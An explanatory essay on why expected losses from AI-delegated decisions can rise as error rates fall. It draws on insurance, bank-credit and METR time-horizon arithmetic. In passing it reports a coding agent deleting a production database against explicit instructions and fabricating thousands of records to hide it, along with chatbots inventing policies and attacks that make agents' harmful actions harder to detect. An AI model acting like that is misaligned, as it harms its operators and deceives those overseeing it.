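# Why rarer AI errors can bring larger expected losses as delegated stakes grow

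## The argument and the terms it uses

When people delegate decisions to an AI system, their expected loss depends on how many decisions they delegate, how often the system gets one wrong, and how much loss each error causes. Progress in AI tends to lower the error rate, but the expected loss can still grow if people respond by delegating more decisions, or decisions where errors cause larger losses. Insurers, banks and safety engineers used this arithmetic of risk long before AI.

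Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent (an AI system that acts through software tools) to issue $100 refunds. The agent wrongly pays out one refund in 100, and the retailer never recovers the money, so the expected loss is $1 per refund. The retailer then switches to a more reliable agent and lets it release supplier payments of $1 million. The new agent errs on one payment in 10,000, again losing the full amount, so the expected loss is $100 per payment. Errors are 100 times rarer, but each one loses 10,000 times as much money, so the expected loss per decision is 100 times larger. If the supplier payments were $10,000 each, the expected loss would be $1 per payment, the same as for the refunds.

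The expected loss of $100 per payment is an average. About one payment in 10,000 loses $1 million, and the rest lose almost nothing. Over its first 1,000 payments, the retailer has an expected loss of $100,000 but roughly a 90% chance of seeing no error. Over 1,000 refunds, it would expect ten errors and a loss of $1,000, and it would almost certainly notice. The payment agent will therefore usually show fewer errors than the refund agent, even though its expected loss is larger.

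### Definitions

A *delegated decision* is a choice or action that an AI system carries out without a person making a fresh decision about it. A clerk who told an agent last month to pay any refund under $100 has delegated those decisions, while a clerk who reads each refund the agent proposes and judges the claim independently has not.

The *raw error rate* is how often the system errs before any check, and the *catch rate* is the share of those errors that a check stops before they do harm. The *error rate*, p, is the probability that a delegated decision produces a harmful error that nobody catches in time:

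p = raw error rate × (1 − catch rate)

The payment agent might err on one payment in 1,000, and a verification step might stop 90% of the bad payments, leaving the example's rate of one in 10,000. If the retailer drops the verification step to save time, p rises to one in 1,000 even though the AI system has not changed.

Failing to finish a task is not by itself an error in this sense. An agent that stops because it cannot match an invoice to a supplier takes up a few minutes of somebody's time, while an agent that pays the wrong supplier loses the payment. Most published test scores don't distinguish between the two. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an accuracy score cannot separate an incomplete output from a deleted file. Safety engineers in aviation and nuclear power assess the probability of a failure separately from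 its consequences, and may prefer a part that fails fairly often but harmlessly to one that fails rarely but catastrophically.

*Stakes* are the loss a decision could cause if it went wrong. *Severity* is the loss that actually results from an error, and S is its average. A $1 million payment to the wrong account has stakes of $1 million; if the bank recovers $600,000, the severity is $400,000. Checking a payment before it is sent lowers p, the probability of an error, while recovering money afterwards lowers S.

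*Volume*, N, is the number of decisions delegated in a period. The *expected loss* per decision is p × S, and the total for the period is

L = N × p × S

Two tasks can have the same total expected loss but different expected losses per decision. A million refunds a year carry a total expected loss of $1 million, and so do 10,000 of the large payments, although the expected loss on each payment is a hundred times that on each refund. Someone deciding whether to delegate one more payment needs the per-decision figure, while the company's finance director or insurer needs the total.

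Multiplying the error rate by S gives the exact expected loss per decision only if S is the average loss among errors. Using the average stakes of all decisions instead can give a very inaccurate estimate. Suppose half of an agent's decisions are routine, with $100 at stake and an error rate of one in 10,000, and half are unusual, with $1 million at stake and an error rate of one in 1,000. Multiplying the average error rate by the average stakes gives about $275 per decision. The true figure is about $500, because most of the errors occur in the high-stakes decisions.

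### Where the reasoning comes from

In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) give a general account of risk, in which an analyst answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answers for each scenario form a triplet of description, probability and damage, and the risk is the whole set of triplets. Sorting the scenarios by damage and adding up their probabilities from the worst one down produces a "risk curve", which gives the chance of losing at least any given amount. Expected loss is the mean of that curve.

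They thought the mean was a poor substitute for the curve because "probability times consequence" equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. The two agents illustrate the difference. The refund agent, at a million refunds a year, would lose within about 2% of $1 million in nearly every year, assuming its errors are independent. The payment agent, at 10,000 payments, has the same expected loss, but it would lose nothing in about 37% of years and $2 million or more in about 26%. A company might reasonably pay to avoid the second pattern. The mean is still the natural place to start, because it adds up across decisions and splits into factors that people can measure. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page from an engineering textbook, presents the expected value, in units such as euros per year, as an often-used definition of risk and the set of triplets as the more general one.

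Kaplan and Garrick also separated frequency, which is the result of repeated trials, from probability, which is a degree of belief. The retailer can measure the refund agent's error rate of one in 100 by counting errors. A company that has made only 500 large payments has too few to measure an error rate of one in 10,000, so that figure is mostly a judgement.

Insurers use the same split. Werner and Modlin, in a textbook on setting insurance prices, define frequency as claims divided by exposures (the insured units, such as one house for one year) and severity as losses divided by claims. With 100,000 claims on 2 million exposures, frequency is 5%. If those claims cost $300 million, severity is $3,000. Multiplying the two gives $150 per exposure, which insurers call the pure premium. If each delegated decision is treated as an exposure, the pure premium is the expected loss per decision.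 Insurers track frequency and severity separately because they can change for different reasons.

Banks split the size of the loss once more. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) gives the formula

EL = PD × LGD × EAD

PD is the probability that a borrower defaults within a year, EAD is the amount outstanding at default, and LGD is the percentage of that amount the bank fails to recover. On a $1 million loan with a 2% chance of default and 40% unrecovered, the expected loss is $8,000. Banks treat such losses as a cost of doing business and cover them through pricing and provisions. They hold capital for years when losses are well above average.

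Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, carry the bank formula over to AI agents. The two are Federal Reserve researchers writing in their own names, and their August 2026 paper replaces each factor in turn:

expected harm ≈ probability of harmful action × severity given harm × blast radius

The unit of analysis is an episode, such as one customer session, in which an agent takes up to T consequential steps. If each step has a chance h of being harmful, the probability of at least one harmful action is 1 − (1 − h)^T. The paper describes this probability as rising faster than proportionally with T, but the formula gives slightly less than proportional growth. An agent with a one in 10,000 chance of harm per step has about a one in 100 chance over 100 steps, so the length of an unreviewed run matters as much as the care taken at each step. Severity replaces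 LGD and is the magnitude of the harm multiplied by the share that nobody detects and repairs in time. Blast radius, the counterpart of EAD, is what the action can reach, counted in records, accounts, systems or dollars.

Nagaraj and Lee use an "approximately equal" sign in their formula because they expect the three factors to rise together. In their simulation, which uses illustrative parameters, the true expected loss is 2.1 times the product of the separate averages. The factors rise together in their model because an attacker triggers harmful actions, hides them and widens their reach. Honest mistakes lack that common cause, but they can show the same pattern whenever unfamiliar cases also carry larger losses, as in the example of the routine and unusual decisions.

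*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a paper by insurers and AI researchers, proposes nearly the same formula for pricing insurance for AI agents. It multiplies severity, probability and usage, then adjusts the result for the system, the sector and the chance of many losses at once.

| Setting | How often | How much | How many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated decisions | error rate, p | severity, S | volume, N |
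| Insurance | claim frequency | claim severity | exposures |
| Bank lending | PD | LGD × EAD | loans |
| AI agents, after the bank formula | probability of harmful action | severity given harm × blast radius | episodes |
| AI agents, for insurance pricing | probability | severity | usage |

### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Arithmetic: the expected loss from delegated decisions in a period is N × p × S.
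2. Arithmetic: if N × S rises by a larger factor than p falls by, expected loss rises.
3. A claim about the world: as AI systems improve, p falls.
4. A claim about the world: as p falls, people delegate more decisions, and decisions with more at stake.
5. A claim about the world: in some fields and over some periods, N × S grows by a larger factor than p falls by.

Conclusion: in those fields and periods, the expected loss from delegated decisions rises even though each decision is less likely to go wrong.

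Expected losses rise only if N × S grows by a larger factor than p falls. One reason to expect this is that people may delegate more as errors become rarer, but the argument doesn't depend on that response, since companies might also delegate more simply because AI became cheaper. Expected losses can also fall. Trout and colleagues report that patient deaths in American anaesthesia fell from about one in 10,000 in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Insurance premiums fell substantially even though the average payment per malpractice claim rose, because the drop in errors outweighed the higher payments.

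Early evidence for AI is mixed and rough. The same report compares an index of AI incidents with an index of AI use from 2023 to 2025. Incidents grew by about 100% a year and use by about 350%, so over the two years the number of incidents roughly quadrupled while incidents per unit of use fell by roughly 80%. The incident index mixes deliberate misuse with mistakes, and the report describes the data as too noisy for strong conclusions. It also describes the largest losses per incident as rising, with examples ranging from an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to a 2025 lawsuit over false statements in Google's AI search results, which reportedly cost a solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts.

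The conclusion is about gross loss, which leaves out what people gain by delegating and what they would have lost by making the same decisions themselves. A rising L therefore does not show that delegating was unwise. Stating every loss in dollars also assumes that money can compensate for it, which is not true of irreversible harm.

### Mistakes without malice

The errors discussed here are mistakes, in which an AI system causes harm without knowing that its outputs will lead to it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), distinguishes mistakes from misuse, in which a user sets out to do harm, and from misalignment, in which the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. Its example of a mistake is an agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line, unaware that the line needs maintenance,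 and causes an outage. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls much the same group of errors "accidents" and traces them to causes such as missing information, coding errors and inadequate testing.

Intent affects how well past error rates predict expected losses. An attacker looks for the most damaging weakness and changes method when a defence improves, so last year's error rate is a poor guide to next year's. Honest mistakes aren't deliberate, so a rate measured in past use is a better guide to them, at least while the work stays similar.

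The boundary between mistakes and misalignment is blurred in practice. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a production database despite explicit instructions not to make changes. Rabanser and colleagues cite the case as a failure of reliability. Trout and colleagues classify it as an alignment failure and add that the agent fabricated about 4,000 records to cover the deletion. The fabrication is much harder to explain as a mistake than the deletion is. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools available to agents, puts mistakes and misalignment in one category and stresses that in both cases agents did damage because they had tools to send emails, execute code and modify databases. An agent without such tools can mislead a person but cannot itself move money. Stakes therefore depend heavily on the access people grant, whatever the error rate.

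Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their programme because they expect mistakes to cause severe harm much less often than misuse or misalignment. They argue that ordinary safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely and should work about as well on AI. By severe they mean harm to humanity on a significant scale, which is far worse than a lost payment or even a regional power cut, so expected losses from smaller harms could still grow a great deal without contradicting their judgement. Each of their four remedies acts on a term in the formula. More capable systems lower the raw error rate, and automatic "shields" that verify an action before it takes effect raise the catch rate. Staged deployment holds down N while experience accumulates. Keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes limits S, but only while the people in charge refuse to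 delegate those decisions.

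## When falling error rates still leave expected loss rising

Volume, error rate and severity change at different speeds, and whether expected loss rises or falls depends on their combined effect. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications because of AI, while better screening halves its error rate. Harmful approvals rise by half (3 × ½ = 1.5), even though each review is more accurate.

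### The growth condition

The same multiplication works for all three factors. If volume, error rate and severity each change by some factor over a year, the expected loss changes by the product of the three. Taking logarithms of L = N × p × S turns the product into a sum:

ln L = ln N + ln p + ln S

The speed at which a quantity's logarithm changes is its continuous growth rate, so

growth rate of L = growth rate of N + growth rate of S − rate of decline of p

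Total expected loss therefore rises when volume and severity together grow faster than the error rate falls. This is the *growth condition*. Expected loss per decision is p × S, which doesn't depend on volume, so it rises only when severity alone grows faster than the error rate falls. A company can meet the first condition without meeting the second, in which case its expected loss per decision falls while its yearly total rises.

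Ordinary yearly percentages can be added in this way only when they are small. Werner and Modlin combine a 1% yearly fall in the frequency of insurance claims with a 2% yearly rise in their severity, and get a 1% rise in loss per insured unit. With larger changes, such as a 50% fall in errors and a 50% rise in severity, the loss per decision falls by a quarter (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75), even though the percentages add to zero. Severity has to rise by 100% to offset a 50% fall in errors, and by 900% to offset a 90% fall.

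Average severity can rise even when people have not delegated decisions with more at stake. *Basic Ratemaking* (2016), a textbook, gives the example of an insurer that persuades its customers to accept a higher deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays. Small claims disappear, so claims become less frequent and the average claim probably gets larger. Improvements in AI could have the same effect. Suppose a system makes 100 errors a month, of which 90 cost $10 each and ten cost $1,000 each, and an update removes all the $10 errors. Errors fall by 90% and average severity rises from $109 to $1,000, but the monthly loss falls from $10,900 to $10,000. The growth condition still gives the right answer here, because severity grew about ninefold while errors fell tenfold, whereas someone who looked only at severity would wrongly conclude that the loss had risen.

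Inflation can also raise severity. In US car insurance, claims became less frequent between 2002 and 2022 while the average claim grew, according to the Insurance Research Council's *Trends in Personal Auto Insurance Claims 2002–2022* (2023). The average claim rose sharply after 2020, partly because car parts and repairs became more expensive.

### Doubling and halving times

AI researchers often express trends as doubling times. A quantity that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) a year, and in these terms the growth condition is

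1 / (doubling time of volume) + 1 / (doubling time of severity) > 1 / (halving time of errors)

Loss per decision rises if severity takes less time to double than errors take to halve.

Suppose the error rate halves every 12 months and the severity of errors doubles every nine. Over a year, severity grows by a factor of 2^(12/9), or about 2.52, while the error rate falls by half. Expected loss per decision therefore grows by a factor of about 1.26, or 26% a year, and doubles every three years. If the volume of decisions also doubles every year, it offsets the fall in the error rate, and total expected loss grows as fast as severity, by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

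The table gives results for other illustrative rates. The last two columns show the loss after one year as a multiple of the initial loss.

| Errors halve every | Severity doubles every | Volume doubles every | Loss per decision | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 9 months | 12 months | 1.26 | 2.52 |
| 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 12 months | 24 months | 12 months | 0.71 | 1.41 |
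| 12 months | 24 months | 24 months | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 6 months | 9 months | 12 months | 0.63 | 1.26 |
| 6 months | 12 months | 12 months | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 6 months | 24 months | 24 months | 0.35 | 0.50 |

In the fifth row, errors fall faster than either severity or volume grows, but total expected loss still rises by 26% a year. Comparing the fall in errors with each kind of growth separately would not reveal this rise.

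Past trends can be expressed as doubling and halving times in the same way. In the indices that Trout and colleagues compiled, AI use doubled about every five and a half months, while incidents per unit of use halved about every ten months. American anaesthesia deaths halved about every six years, and average malpractice payments presumably took longer to double, since premiums fell.

A one-off improvement also has less effect over time than a change in the rate of improvement. Naito calculates this for human reviewers, whose workload is the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one takes. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity delays overload by only 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95% cut in workload delays it by 11.4 years. Lowering the growth rate has a larger effect because it slows growth in every later year.

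In the worked example, expected loss per decision doubles every three years. A new safeguard that halves the error rate once returns the loss to its level of three years earlier, and then it starts to rise again. If the error rate instead began to halve every nine months, expected loss per decision would stop rising.

### How volume can raise the error rate

The growth condition uses the error rate after checks. If people do the checking, growth in volume can raise that rate by lowering the share of errors they catch.

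Suppose reviewers can check 1,000 AI decisions a day and catch 90% of the errors in what they check. If the AI system makes 1,000 decisions a day and errs on 1% of them, it makes ten errors a day on average, and one gets through and causes harm. Volume then doubles to 2,000 decisions a day, and a better model halves the raw error rate to 0.5%. The system still makes ten errors a day, but the reviewers can check only half of the decisions. They catch 4.5 errors on average, and the other 5.5 cause harm, up from one a day before. The error rate after checks has risen from 0.1% to 0.275%, even though the raw error rate has halved.

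In Naito's model, too, reviewers whose workload exceeds their capacity skip some items or check each one less thoroughly, so they detect a smaller share of the errors. He calls the capacity limit a hypothesis that nobody has yet calibrated, but cites evidence of the effect from patent offices. Examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Automated checks can scale more easily with volume, so the problem is worst in fields that rely on people to review AI output.

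### When stakes reach a ceiling

Severity cannot grow indefinitely. A company cannot lose more money on a payment than it has or can borrow, and once it has delegated its largest payments, it has no larger ones to delegate. Error rates may keep falling after that.

Suppose severity triples every year for five years and then stops growing, while the error rate halves every year throughout. Expected loss per decision grows by a factor of 1.5 a year for the first five years, peaking at about 7.6 times its starting level. It then halves each year and returns to its starting level after nearly eight years, almost three years after the peak.

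At the peak, each decision is 1/32 as likely to go wrong as at the start, but 243 times as much is at stake. If volume stays constant, losses over the eight years total about 26 times the starting annual loss, compared with eight times if annual losses had stayed the same. The argument may therefore apply to a dangerous period rather than a permanent trend.

The length of the recovery depends on how fast severity grew relative to the fall in errors. If severity grows for T years before it stops, then

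time to return = T × (growth rate of severity ÷ rate of decline of errors − 1)

When severity triples and errors halve each year, the ratio is ln 3 ÷ ln 2, or about 1.58, so the recovery takes 2.9 years. If severity had quadrupled each year, expected loss would have peaked at 32 times its starting level, and the recovery would have taken as long as the rise.

Two assumptions behind this recovery could fail. The first is that errors continue to fall. If the error rate levels off after five years, loss per decision stays at 7.6 times its starting level. The second, which matters only for total loss, is that volume grows more slowly than errors decline. If volume doubles every year, total loss triples each year until it reaches 243 times its starting level, then stays there even as loss per decision falls.

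A ceiling on each loss also slows the growth of severity before most losses reach it. Werner and Modlin give an example of five claims, of between $10,000 and $50,000, that each grow by 10%. If an insurer pays at most $25,000 per claim, its total rises by only 3.5%, while the part of the losses above the limit rises by 31%. The policyholder or the injured party bears that faster-growing part, so an insurer's records could show severity levelling off while the full loss was still growing quickly. If the company instead stops its agents from making any payment above $25,000, delegated payments cannot cause those larger losses.

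Road deaths have followed a similar path. Kopits and Cropper (2003), in *Traffic Fatalities and Economic Growth*, studied 88 countries between 1963 and 1999. They split deaths per person into two factors:

deaths per person = vehicles per person × deaths per vehicle

As countries became richer, vehicles per person rose and, beyond a low level of income, deaths per vehicle fell. In poorer countries, vehicles per person usually rose faster than deaths per vehicle fell, so road deaths per person increased. Between 1975 and 1998, they rose by 44% in Malaysia and 237% in Colombia. In richer countries, deaths per vehicle fell faster than vehicles per person rose, and deaths per person fell by 63% in Canada over the same period. Kopits and Cropper estimate that deaths per person peak at a per capita income of about $8,600 in 1985 international dollars, though their eight models give peaks from about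 $4,800 to $10,800.

Vehicles per person never fell as incomes grew, but deaths per person declined because vehicle ownership grew more slowly at higher incomes while deaths per vehicle kept falling. Kopits and Cropper attribute the falling death rate per vehicle partly to spending on road safety and partly to more people travelling in vehicles instead of on foot. For expected AI losses to peak and then fall in the same way, delegation would have to grow more slowly, investment in reliability would have to continue, or both. The stakes of delegated decisions can also grow, whereas a road death is no more severe in a richer country.

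*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) describes another reason for a peak. The paper studies technologies that could end civilisation, a far larger harm than the losses discussed here. In its theoretical model, a planner becomes willing to pay more for safety as wealth grows. This can produce a "Kuznets curve", economists' term for a harm that rises and then falls as incomes grow. The planner weighs everyone's losses, but a company that pays for only part of the harm its agents cause has less reason to spend on safety, so the peak might come later or be higher.

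### When errors concentrate in high-stakes decisions

Multiplying the average error rate by the average stakes can give a badly wrong estimate of expected loss, as the earlier example of routine and unusual decisions showed. A company may still use this method because it is more likely to know those two averages than the average loss per error, particularly if it has seen few errors.

For a single decision with error probability p and loss s if it goes wrong, the expected loss is p × s. Averaging over all decisions gives

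mean of (p × s) = mean of p × mean of s + covariance of p and s

The covariance is positive when decisions with more at stake are also more likely to go wrong, and negative when they are less likely to. Multiplying the average stake by the average error rate gives the correct expected loss only when the covariance is zero.

Suppose a company delegates 1,000 decisions. In 990 of them, $100 is at stake each time and the error rate is 0.1%, which gives an expected loss of $99. In the other ten, $100,000 is at stake each time and the error rate is 2%, which gives $20,000. The total is about $20,100. The average error rate is 0.119% and the average amount at stake is $1,099, and multiplying these by 1,000 decisions gives about $1,300. The $18,800 difference comes from the covariance between the error rate and the amount at stake.

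A falling average error rate can be misleading. With the same figures, eliminating every error in the company's routine decisions would cut its average error rate by 83% but its expected loss by only 0.5%.

A change in the mix of decisions also has a large effect. Suppose the error rate halves for both kinds of decision, but the company replaces 40 routine decisions with large ones, so that it now delegates 950 routine decisions and 50 large ones. The expected loss rises from $20,100 to about $50,000, roughly two and a half times as much. The average error rate falls by only 18%, because large decisions, which go wrong more often, now make up a greater share of the total.

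Calculating the expected loss for each kind of decision and then adding the results avoids the problem. Srivastava (2026) points out in *R-BED* that expected losses can be added this way even when the decisions are not independent.

There are good reasons to expect a positive covariance. High-stakes decisions often take more steps. At the earlier rate of one harmful error in 10,000 steps, a five-step refund goes wrong about once in 2,000 attempts and a 200-step contract negotiation about once in 50. High-stakes decisions are also rarer, so developers have fewer examples to train and test on, and each decision is more likely to have unusual features. Srivastava and Sah note in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) that highly automated systems may process more decisions and so encounter more edge cases, which would raise their measured failure rates.

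The opposite is also plausible, because people check important decisions more carefully. Srivastava and Sah mention that highly automated systems may receive more rigorous testing. According to Nagaraj and Lee, US supervisory guidance calls for banks to validate a model more intensively when its decisions are more important. Srivastava proposes a similar rule for AI systems, under which a company could rely on a safeguard in a high-consequence use only after measuring how well it works. He says nobody has yet tested his proposed rules in practice.

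Good checks can reverse the result. If a second approval cut the error rate on the ten large decisions from 2% to 0.001%, those decisions would add only $10 to the expected loss, for a total of $109. Multiplying the averages would then give about $1,090, ten times the correct figure.

Which effect is stronger probably depends on the kind of decision. Large payments are easy to identify, and a company can require a second approval above a set amount. Other decisions have no amount attached. An agent that deletes a folder it judges unused may be deleting temporary files or the only copy of a customer database, and a rule based on transaction size would treat the two alike. Extra checks reduce losses only where somebody has recognised the stakes in advance, so errors may concentrate in high-stakes decisions that nobody recognised as such.

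### Wrong-way risk

Banks face a closely related problem called *wrong-way risk*, in which the amount a bank would lose if a borrower or trading partner defaulted tends to grow as default becomes more likely.

Nagaraj and Lee applied the idea to AI agents by simulating 500,000 customer sessions, each with 12 consequential steps. In 3% of sessions, an attack raises the chance of a financially harmful action at each step from 0.4% to 18%. At the same time, it lowers the share of the harm that the company can detect and repair from 85% to 25% and multiplies the reach of the agent's actions by 2.5. Multiplying the separate averages gives an expected financial loss of $838 per session, but the true figure in the simulation is $1,775.

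The difference is larger among the worst 1% of outcomes, where attacks account for 98% despite occurring in 3% of sessions. The parameters are illustrative, so neither the dollar amounts nor the factor of 2.1 is an estimate for any real system. But whatever the exact numbers, multiplying separate averages understates the expected loss whenever the factors rise and fall together.

Unfamiliar conditions could make the same factors rise together without a deliberate attack. Suppose two of a company's suppliers merge, and the new firm changes its bank details and invoice format. The payment agent is more likely to misread the new invoices, the verification step designed around the old format is less likely to catch the mistake, and the combined firm's invoices are larger. The company's average error rate over the year might hardly change, because such periods are short. Testing the agent on ordinary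 invoices would not reveal the problem either, and improving it on those invoices would lower the measured error rate but remove little of the expected loss.

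## How fast AI error rates are falling

Applying the growth condition requires a halving time for the error rate, but few organisations publish how often their AI agents make harmful errors. The best-known long-running measurements, from the research nonprofit METR, instead track whether agents can complete tasks at all. METR's main measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task an AI can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human.

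Time horizons now grow about tenfold a year. For a task of fixed length, this implies that the failure rate falls each year to between a quarter and a tenth of its previous level, depending on how failure varies with task length. Harmful errors could fall more slowly, and a company that keeps delegating longer tasks may see no fall.

### How METR measures time horizons

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program scores the result. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks against the clock, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. Each AI agent then attempts every task about six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

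success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, H is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the success rate is one half), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. For example, the 80% horizon is H × (1/4)^(1/β).

An agent with a two-hour horizon has an even chance on two-hour tasks on average, but its chances vary widely from task to task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, attempted tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can run, and agents usually finish several times faster.

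Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. METR's earlier tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. From 2019 to 2025, horizons doubled more slowly, about every seven months.

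The rate of growth is better established than any single horizon. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) estimates a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than 20. The human times for long tasks are a particular weakness, because when METR (2026) enlarged its task set that month, it had measured them for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

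*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human task times through the whole analysis. A plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The halving time of errors depends on the doubling time, so such mistakes affect it less than they affect the horizons. The trend could still be distorted if the people who attempted the harder tasks were more skilled, because METR would then have recorded those tasks as shorter than they really are. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

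METR has found that time horizons grew similarly in other kinds of work, but from very different starting points. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. In some work, a task's length may be a poor guide to its difficulty. METR mentions a puzzling result from SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark of priced programming jobs, in which a job's price had no correlation with a model's success rate. A job's price is different from the loss an error in it could cause, but the result is a reason not to assume that AI systems do better or worse on more valuable work.

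### From time horizons to failure rates

A company that wants its agent to issue refunds correctly 99.9% of the time learns little from a 50% horizon alone. It also needs to know how failure varies with task length. The simplest assumption comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, who proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of human work that a task contains. The success rate then halves with every additional H of task length:

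success rate = 2^(−t / H)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Nagaraj and Lee's formula for an episode of T steps has the same form. In both, a task is a series of steps, and a single failure spoils the result.

Under this model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, the 99% horizon about 1/70, and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700. METR estimated horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, which fits the first ratio reasonably well. Ord calculated that if horizons doubled every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon. If they doubled every 3.6 months, the delay would be a little under two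 years.

Ord changed his mind in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits a new analysis of METR's data by Gus Hamilton, who used the Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long machine parts or patients survive:

success rate = exp(−(λt)^k)

The parameter λ sets the overall risk of failure, and k sets how that risk changes during a task. The risk is constant if k is 1, as in Ord's first model, and declines as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model. Ord puts the typical value at about 0.6, though estimates for some leading models are as high as 0.9, compared with about 0.37 for the human professionals. Newer models had a lower λ, so they failed less often at every stage, but k changed little.

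With k below 1, agents do better than Ord's first model predicted on tasks longer than their horizon, and worse on shorter ones. The shorter tasks matter more to a company that delegates only what its agent nearly always completes. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 20 hours, its 99% horizon would be about 17 minutes with a constant risk, but only about one minute with a k of 0.6.

A declining risk could mean that agents get past the hard part of a task early and then rarely fail. Mixing easy and hard tasks could also produce this pattern, as Ord pointed out in 2025, even if the risk within each task were constant. GPT-5 failed a third of the tasks every time, which suggests that differences between tasks explain at least some of the decline.

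Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same kind of clustering across 26 AI systems and 228 tasks. When a system attempted a task several times, every attempt had the same outcome in 83% of cases. The expected figure would have been about 60% if task length alone had determined the chance of success on each attempt. A company may therefore be able to identify the tasks its agent fails and keep them for people. Running the agent a second time is a weaker check, because it will often fail again.

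### Why the 99% horizon is unknown

METR does not report a 99% horizon. Agents succeed 99% of the time only on very short tasks. Such tasks are hard to design, it is hard to measure how long people take on them, and METR would need many of them to observe enough failures. METR estimates that it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If scoring mistakes made 2% of the tasks impossible to pass, no agent could score above 98%, and METR would estimate every agent's 99% horizon as zero.

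METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have almost the same doubling time. This is fairly weak evidence, since the two horizons are not independent measurements. METR reads both off the same fitted two-parameter curve.

The choice of curve has little effect on the estimated horizon near 50% success but a large effect at 99%. Ord reports that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the one from METR's curve. If k is 0.6, a task with a 1% failure rate under METR's curve would have a failure rate of about 6% under the Weibull curve. METR's curve fits the data slightly better, but Ord slightly favours the Weibull because he finds it more plausible on general grounds. He considers the 99% horizon deeply uncertain.

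Variations on METR's own curve also give different results. In a March note, METR (2026) tested several modelling choices on Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Extending that curve to 99% gives a horizon of about 20 seconds. METR also tried using one value of β for all models, which predicted results on unseen tasks better. This lowers the 50% horizon to a little over eight hours but raises the extrapolated 99% horizon to about two minutes.

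Occasional failures on very easy tasks cause part of the difference. METR's curve can fit them only by becoming flatter, which lowers the 99% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. When METR replaced every result on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its record. A model can therefore have a longer 50% horizon partly because it fails more often on easy tasks.

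### How fast failures fall on a fixed task

The yearly change in the failure rate is easier to estimate than its level. When a task is much shorter than the horizon, the Weibull formula simplifies to

failure rate ≈ (λt)^k ≈ 0.69 × (t / H)^k

Each doubling of the horizon therefore multiplies the failure rate on a fixed task by 2^(−k), so the time the failure rate takes to halve is the horizon's doubling time divided by k. The table applies this to METR's doubling times. Its figures are calculated from fitted curves, and neither METR nor Ord measured them as trends.

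| k | Failures halve every (3.6-month doubling) | Yearly fall | Failures halve every (7-month doubling) | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 months | 10 times | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| 0.9 | 4 months | 8 times | 7.8 months | 2.9 times |
| 0.6 | 6 months | 4 times | 11.7 months | 2 times |

Suppose an agent with a 20-hour horizon performs a task that takes a person ten minutes. If k is 1, the agent fails about 0.6% of the time, and a year later, with a horizon of about 200 hours, it fails about 0.06% of the time. If k is 0.6, it fails almost 4% of the time at first and about 1% a year later. By the growth condition, loss per decision still rises when k is 0.6 if severity doubles in less than six months.

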